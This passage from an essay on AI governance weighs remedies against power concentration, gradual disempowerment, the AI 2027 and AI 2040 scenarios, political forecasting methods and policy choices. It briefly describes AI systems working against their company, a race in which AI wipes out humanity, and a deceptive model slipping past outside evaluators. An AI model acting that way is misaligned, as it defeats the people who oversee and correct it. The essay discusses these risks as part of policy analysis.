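Cotra suggests two remedies, and says both would need a third party to check compliance. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would prevent exclusive access, but it would also force companies to release models they considered too dangerous, and a company could evade it by charging an enormous price. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. This would protect better against companies than against heads of government, who have more influence over what the law says and who interprets it.

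### One project or several

One response to the race is to merge the West's developers into a single project, which would have less reason to cut corners without a Western rival. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that this would reduce racing among Western developers, but argues that the loss of rivals would also concentrate power. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, including secret loyalties. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives more people access. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would work more closely with a government headed by one president.

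Whether a single project is better than a race between companies depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and there is a 4% chance that somebody gains permanent control. The chance of avoiding both disasters is about 74%. A single project with a 5% chance of an accident would do better if its chance of leading to permanent control was below 22%. If regulation cut each company's chance of an accident to 2% and the single project's stayed at 5%, the project's chance of leading to permanent control would have to be below 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison counts the two disasters as equally bad.

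Forethought thinks governments could do quite a lot to regulate a race among Western companies, and that competition encourages some safety work. It also doubts that merging would ease the race with China. Combining all the West's computers could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause, but China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the model or blockade Taiwan. Partly for these reasons, Forethought leans against a merger.

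Checks and balances could make a single project safer. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could ban it from lobbying. But the project's managers would have to keep choosing to limit themselves, whereas competing projects limit one another whether or not anyone wants them to.

Seats on a governing council might not help much either. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of nine. A company called Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Its systems draft most of the proposals and control what the other members learn, so its executives never need to win a vote by force. Apex therefore has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though the council holds formal authority.

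Another option is to involve several governments. Amodei told CBS in September that "one single government could abuse this technology just as easily" as a company, and favoured some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. He added that this would take years. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that Amodei expects extremely powerful AI as early as 2027, so the oversight could come after the decisions it was meant to govern.

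Forethought's note on world government proposes a coalition of democracies whose members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. The agreement would expire after some years, as the satellite organisation Intelsat's first agreement did, so that people could design something better. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain votes by creating digital citizens. The note is a work in progress and leaves out many practical considerations. A coalition would leave most of humanity without a vote, and the excluded countries would have a strong motive to steal the technology or attack the project.

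*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes a plan to slow the race and spread power at the same time. The world would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that so many competitors would usually make a race more dangerous. The plan avoids that danger only if the countries involved can enforce the delay, which they would do partly by being able to destroy one another's computers.

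### Losing control without anyone taking it

All of these routes end with particular people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an outcome in which nearly everyone, including chief executives and presidents, loses power without anyone seizing it. It shares Davidson and colleagues' premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People have some deliberate influence through voting and shopping, but they also benefit because companies have to pay workers, who are then customers, and states have to keep their taxpayers reasonably healthy and content. If AI did the work, these incentives would weaken even if no one intended any harm.

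People could become powerless without becoming poor. About 60% of US national income currently goes to labour. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 6%, workers as a group would earn as much as before, but their wages would pay for only 6% of what the economy produced. Most of the rest might be goods and services that AI-run companies made for one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse version, in which those companies would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities.

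Oil states are an imperfect test of the claim about governments, since they also get money without needing much work from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, though later researchers have disputed this. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive losing one incentive, but Norway still needs its people as soldiers, officials and workers.

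Kulveit and colleagues argue that executives would lose control even though they choose how much to delegate, because companies that insisted on close human oversight would be slower and would lose to competitors that didn't. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, if an executive can properly investigate 1% of decisions and AI finds a good option 99% of the time, the AI has real authority over about 98% of decisions, since the executive keeps the right to overrule it but almost never has grounds to.

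That would do little harm if the AI's choices served the executive well. People with trustworthy AI advisers might also ask where things were heading, and the advisers would warn them, but Kulveit and colleagues would say that a warning isn't enough. A company that knew delegation was dangerous for humanity would still lose customers by stopping alone, and companies enriched by AI would lobby against a law that made everyone stop together. This is the same coordination problem as in the race to build AI, but across the whole economy.

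*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people slowly lose their influence. That is doubtful, because people who were losing their incomes would still have votes for some time, and voters in American towns have already blocked data centres. A slow decline gives people more chances to resist than a coup does, although each step may seem too small to fight over.

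The outcomes can also overlap. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes the concentration of power in a few hands from a shift of power to many nonhuman actors, and says gradual disempowerment could lead to either. In an intermediate case that Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters don't complain because they are growing richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

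To tell whether people at the top still had control, we would need to see what happened when they overruled their AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's executives could still shelve a finished model, and the company easily survived the delay. It would be harder for them to take back work that the company could no longer do without AI, such as most of its research, while competitors kept using theirs.

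## Analysing decision-makers instead of predicting one future

A coup, a government takeover or a slow loss of control would each depend on what particular people did when they had the chance. Some people who work on AI safety therefore want strategy to start from the decision-makers who actually exist. Their argument, as it stood in spring 2026, has five steps:

1. AGI may come soon, so we already know who will be in charge when it does: Donald Trump, Xi Jinping, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
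2. Events around these people are unpredictable. China might invade Taiwan, for example, or the US government might try to destroy the country's leading AI company.
3. No single plan suits all of these futures. A treaty to pause AI is realistic in some of them, but not if the United States and China are at war.
4. A plan that would save everyone if everyone adopted it is useless unless the key people have reasons to adopt it.
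5. We should therefore study those people and what moves them, and prepare several strategies instead of one.

Much of this is a fair criticism of plans that rely on an ideal government. In 2024, someone who wanted the state to take charge of AI could imagine patient, expert officials. By March 2026, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while still using Claude in a war.

But we can know who the decision-makers are without knowing what they will do. In January 2026 Amodei wanted only limited rules, and in September he called for a slowdown. A planner who had studied him in January might have ruled out a slowdown. Leaders' motives can change unpredictably too, so a strategy that treats them as fixed can be too pessimistic.

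### Who will still be in office

The forecast used in the argument came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so at least half the probability falls after he leaves office. If we spread the 25 percentage points added between those dates evenly over 2028 and 2029, AGI has about a 38% chance of arriving while he is president. Kokotajlo put superintelligence at 50% by the end of 2030, nearly two years into the next presidency.

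Even 38% may be too high. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had assumed no slowdown. If the spring figures left out that possibility, and governments would delay one in five of the early arrivals until after January 2029, the 38% falls to about 30%.

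The other people on the list may keep their positions longer. Xi has no term limit, and founders' voting power protects several of the American executives. Still, three of the companies that Maas listed as leading AGI developers in 2023 have since dropped out, and Nvidia lost and regained its chief executive within two weeks this November.

A defender of the argument can reply that the decisive choices come before AGI. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he expects a president to face the central choice, whether to race or seek a deal with China, in 2028 or 2029. Trump would make that choice if it came in 2028, but it would almost certainly fall to his successor if it came in 2029.

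The reply works best for choices that a successor can't undo. Nobody can recall published model weights, and Anthropic has signed computing contracts that run to 2045. It works less well for choices that rest on a president's authority, because the next president could quickly loosen the new chip rule or ignore the White House accord. Anyone planning for AGI should therefore study the likely 2028 candidates as well as Trump, although neither party has chosen a nominee yet.

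### What a detailed scenario can reveal

Another way to prepare is to write out one possible future in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its coding, then its research. By the autumn of 2027, its newest AI appears to be working against the company, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company races on and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and a handful of people end up with enormous power. The story is based on trends, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, according to the introduction reproduced in Manuel's post *AI 2027*.

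Writing a scenario month by month exposes contradictions that are easy to miss in a general statement. An author who says that AI research will run ten times faster has to say whose chips it will use and which customers will go without. A detailed story also shows where a few people's choices matter most. Readers studying decision-makers can then ask who would sit on such a committee at Anthropic or OpenAI, what those people would know, and what they would lose by stopping. Kokotajlo recommends testing policies in the same way, by writing a plausible story in which a government adopts the policy and checking whether the policy still works. He calls this "scenario scrutiny" and has discussed it with Lawfare.

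He had some success with an earlier scenario, a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. This is impressive, but many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and we mostly hear about the ones that came true.

### False precision and later revisions

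Adding details to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. If a story depends on 20 independent events and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. Yet people tend to feel that a more detailed scenario is more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could not happen without the first group's.

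Kokotajlo replies that readers mistook 2027 for a firm prediction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports him saying it was only a central estimate even when the scenario came out. His co-author Eli Lifland doubted the date more than the story suggested. The group's model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman AI coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He now thinks his own estimate was closer than the model's.

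The forecasters' newer method shows how much depends on facts that nobody knows well. They want to know when AI will write code so well that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI. Let *u* be how many times faster AI makes programmers today, *U* the speed-up at which that point comes, and *d* the number of months in which the gain, *u* − 1, doubles. The wait in months is then

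*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates are 5 months for *d*, 20 for *U* and 2 for *u*, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. But Anthropic's employees put *u*, the present speed-up, at 4, while a METR study found at most 1.2, a figure METR itself thought was too low. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027 and a speed-up of 1.2 gives May 2029. So uncertainty about how useful AI is to programmers today can move the date from one presidency to the next.

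The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029, and by April he had moved it to the middle of 2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). In between, the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) of substantial errors in news reports about its revisions. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but a company or government that had built its whole strategy around the date would have had to change course twice in about a year.

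In August the authors judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in their scenario. They had correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the coding in early 2026. They had wrongly expected China's government to have merged its AI projects and made computing power a top priority by then, and the leading American developer to have better security. Their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

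So the predictions were more accurate about technology than about people. Perhaps closer study of the Chinese Communist Party would have helped, or perhaps political choices are harder to foresee than trends in software. The second explanation would weaken the case for basing a strategy on analysing decision-makers.

Critics also say that the scenario treats rapid progress as inevitable. The group that wrote it has partly conceded this by announcing that its forecasts now describe what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but we can't use them to predict when AGI will arrive in a world where voters, courts and presidents can intervene. The group has also written a scenario in which they do, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction".

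### Forecasting from position, influence and salience

Studying decision-makers still involves prediction. Someone who says that Trump would veto a licensing bill, or that Xi would accept inspectors, is making a political forecast. Such a forecast can be narrower than a whole scenario and easier to check, but it can still be wrong.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades turning such forecasts into calculations. He asks experts for three numbers about each person or group with a stake in a decision. Position is the outcome they are arguing for, on a numbered scale. Influence is how much they could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as possible. Salience is how much of their attention the issue gets. The simplest forecast is an average of the positions in which each one counts in proportion to influence × salience:

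forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience)

Salience is the most helpful addition for AI. Suppose a president has an influence of 80 but a salience of only 20, because a war and an election take up most of the day. A chief executive has an influence of 30 and a salience of 90. Multiplying influence by salience gives the president a weight of 1,600 and the executive a weight of 2,700, so the executive counts for more. If a cyberattack raises the president's salience to 90, the president's weight becomes 7,200, and policy could change abruptly even if nobody has changed their mind.

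One of Bueno de Mesquita's published examples concerns a European dispute over when new emission standards should apply to medium-sized cars. Ten countries wanted delays of 4, 7 or 10 years.

| Preferred delay | Countries | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | UK, France, Italy | 33.6 |

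The weighted average is 7.4 years. Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds bargaining. Each country considers whether to challenge each of the others, given who would support it. Countries that expect to lose give way or compromise, and the process repeats from their new positions. The model predicted a delay of 8.35 years, rising to 9.05 if the talks went on longer. The countries settled on 8.83, so both of the model's predictions were closer than the weighted average.

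Others have found the model less dependable. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, rebuilt it from his publications and largely reproduced the car example, but could not reproduce another of his published examples. When they let the bargaining in the car example continue, the predicted delay did not settle. It was 8.4 years after one round, 9.9 after five, 7.4 after six and 8.8 after seven, so the forecast depends on when the analyst stops. The results were also sensitive to an arbitrary setting for how likely a country is to keep its position if nobody challenges it.

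The model's reputation rests largely on a claim, based on evaluations by the CIA analyst Stanley Feder, that it was right in about 90% of more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, concedes that he isn't sure what this figure measures. A critic, Kesten Green, pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases, and the analysts only half as often. If so, the model's predictions were more precise than the analysts', but it still depended on their knowledge of the subject.

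Predicting a decision may not always require a complicated model. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that, in one large comparison on European Union decisions, a weighted average of the participants' positions did as well as or better than all the elaborate models. Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, which also includes how stubborn each side is, had a median error of 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, against 12.5 for the weighted average, but he had full data for only nine decisions.

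No comparable test exists for decisions about frontier AI. Bueno de Mesquita doesn't expect his model to work where markets alone determine the outcome, and competition for customers shapes much of what developers do. An analyst still needs to know what an official wants, how much the official could change, and whether the official is paying attention before trying to predict what the official will do.

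### How well experts foresee politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts from experts in the 1980s. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he said that experts who claimed to be 90% sure of something were right only about 70% of the time. He calls people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many ideas foxes. The hedgehogs were more confident and more popular with television producers, but on average they were worse forecasters.

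Tetlock's earlier research found that experts had trouble beating base rates, meaning how often something has happened in the past, when they predicted changes of leader and changes of policy. A strategy based on today's decision-makers needs to get these predictions right. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects a popular version of the findings, that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

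Base rates are a good corrective to the idea that we already know who will be in charge. Suppose each of five leaders has an independent 10% chance of leaving office in any year. The chance that at least one of them has gone within three years is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

An analyst who looks at the five one at a time, and finds each secure, can easily miss this.

Tetlock and his colleagues also checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. The questions were about things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, another version of the study, scores forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a country where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect forecasting 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.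 On changes to national borders, specialists had no such advantage.

These scores somewhat overstate the forecasters' skill, because some comparisons were easy, such as whether Pakistan or Ireland was more likely to build a bomb. The samples were also small. Still, the scores suggest that the study of decision-makers is most reliable on things that change slowly, such as founders' voting rights, the Senate's rules and the world's dependence on ASML's machines. A specialist can say something useful about these several years ahead, whereas a president's opinion of an AI company can change in a week. Analysts should therefore trust their assessment of who can block whom more than their judgment of anyone's current attitude.

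Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, agrees with Tetlock that knowing many facts about a country doesn't make someone a good forecaster. They disagree about game theory. Tetlock cites a contest in which newspaper readers chose a number from 0 to 100, trying to match two-thirds of the average choice. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same, everyone chooses 0, but Tetlock puts the actual figure at around 18. Bueno de Mesquita objects that readers wanted to win a prize without sharing it, so they were playing a different game. His point is reasonable, but it shows how hard it can be to tell which game people are playing, which is also a problem for anyone modelling the race between AI developers.

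### Choosing policies without one forecast

If both technology and politics are this hard to predict, we can look for policies that would do tolerably well in many futures. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for this, known as robust decision-making. Analysts test a few policies against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding which future is most likely. Then they look for what the failures have in common. For example, a city's water plan might fail only if the climate becomes drier while imported supplies shrink. The city can then fix that weakness or watch for early signs of both changes.

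A planner can compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. A cautious planner chooses the policy whose largest regret across futures is smallest. The planner can consider probabilities afterwards, by asking how likely a bad future would have to be to change the choice.

The method depends on which futures the analysts include. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) describes five futures for this sort of planning, including some in which AI progress levels off. A planner who considered only *AI 2027* would overlook policies that are valuable if progress is slower. "Tolerable" is also a dangerous standard when everybody could die. A policy that does fairly well in nine futures but fails to prevent extinction in the tenth may be worse than one that does poorly in the first nine but prevents extinction in the tenth.

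### Three policies in three political situations

The table applies this approach to three policies. In the first situation, Trump is president, Democrats control Congress, and relations with China are tense but peaceful. In the second, an AI disaster has frightened the US and Chinese governments. In the third, the two countries are at war over Taiwan. Each entry lists the people who must agree and the reasons they might or might not.

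| Policy | Tense peace | Shared alarm | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Company leaders. They want proof that rivals are careful, and hope to avoid stricter laws. | Congress and the president, to satisfy voters. Companies can accept a rule that also binds their rivals. | Company leaders and defence officials. The military needs reliable models, but secrecy would keep most outsiders out. |
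| Verified pause treaty | Trump, Xi and, for a formal treaty, two-thirds of the Senate. Xi might welcome a tie. Trump has little reason to give up a lead. | The two presidents and the Senate. All of them fear losing control of AI, and senators also fear their voters. | The two presidents and the Senate. Neither country would let enemy inspectors into its data centres. |
| Nationalisation | Congress, or Trump alone if the courts allow it. Democrats have little reason to hand him the companies. | Congress and the president. It would be a simple answer to public anger. | The president, with Congress and perhaps the courts deferring to military need. |

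Admitting outside evaluators requires the fewest people to agree. Anthropic has already promised to do it, and a company can do it without waiting for the US or Chinese government. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, so a voluntary arrangement is weakest when the company most wants to hide something. A law would fix that, and several bills in Congress would help, but Congress and the president would have to agree.

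The treaty has by far the most demanding conditions. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's explanation of the proposal in *AI 2040*, describes how the United States and China would control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The proposal estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. It tries to give China believable reasons to agree, chiefly that China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie, but it simply assumes that America's leaders are wise and far-sighted. An analysis that starts from the actual decision-makers would mainly need to find out whether an American president would want the deal.

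Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the United States and China have conflicting reasons for accepting the deal. China would gain access to American research and time to catch up, which Washington would be most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. A shared fear of disaster might make both sides accept less, but it wouldn't settle who got what. A critique of *AI 2040* adds that the plan has no procedure for making decisions after the deal takes effect.

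A treaty also needs the agreement of future leaders. The Obama administration negotiated a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and each new president would need a reason to keep it. If China expects the next president to abandon the deal, it has less reason to sign.

Nationalisation becomes easier as the situation gets worse. One reader objected that *AI 2040* leaves this possibility out, even though a candidate who promised to take over the AI companies could win more support than any rival with a more complicated plan. War would make nationalisation more likely, but the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War suggests that a president couldn't count on the courts to allow it even then.

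We can turn these judgements into rough scores from 0 to 10 that combine how likely a policy is to happen with how much it would help. The scores below are only an illustration.

| Policy | Tense peace | Shared alarm | War | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Treaty | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Nationalisation | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The largest regret for evaluators is smaller than for any other policy, although evaluators are the best policy in only one of the three situations. But if they scored 3 instead of 5 under shared alarm, their largest regret would rise to 6, and they would become the worst choice by this measure. Someone who thinks outside evaluators would miss a deceptive model should give them the lower score.

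A planner doesn't have to choose just one of the three. *AI 2040* puts the chance of a deal like the one it describes at 5–20%, so it would be reckless to rely on one, but preparing for one could still be worthwhile. If a deal were worth 100 and preparation made it two percentage points more likely, preparation would be worth up to 2, which may be far more than it costs.

Some policies, however, interfere with each other. A government that nationalised AI developers might expel outside evaluators, and tighter chip controls could make China less willing to negotiate or more eager for a deal that lifted the controls. Money and political attention spent on one policy also can't be spent on the others.

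Alexander writes that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If engineers started only after a disaster had pushed the US and China to negotiate, the two governments would have to trust each other until the equipment worked, and by then one of the leaders who had wanted the deal might be out of office.
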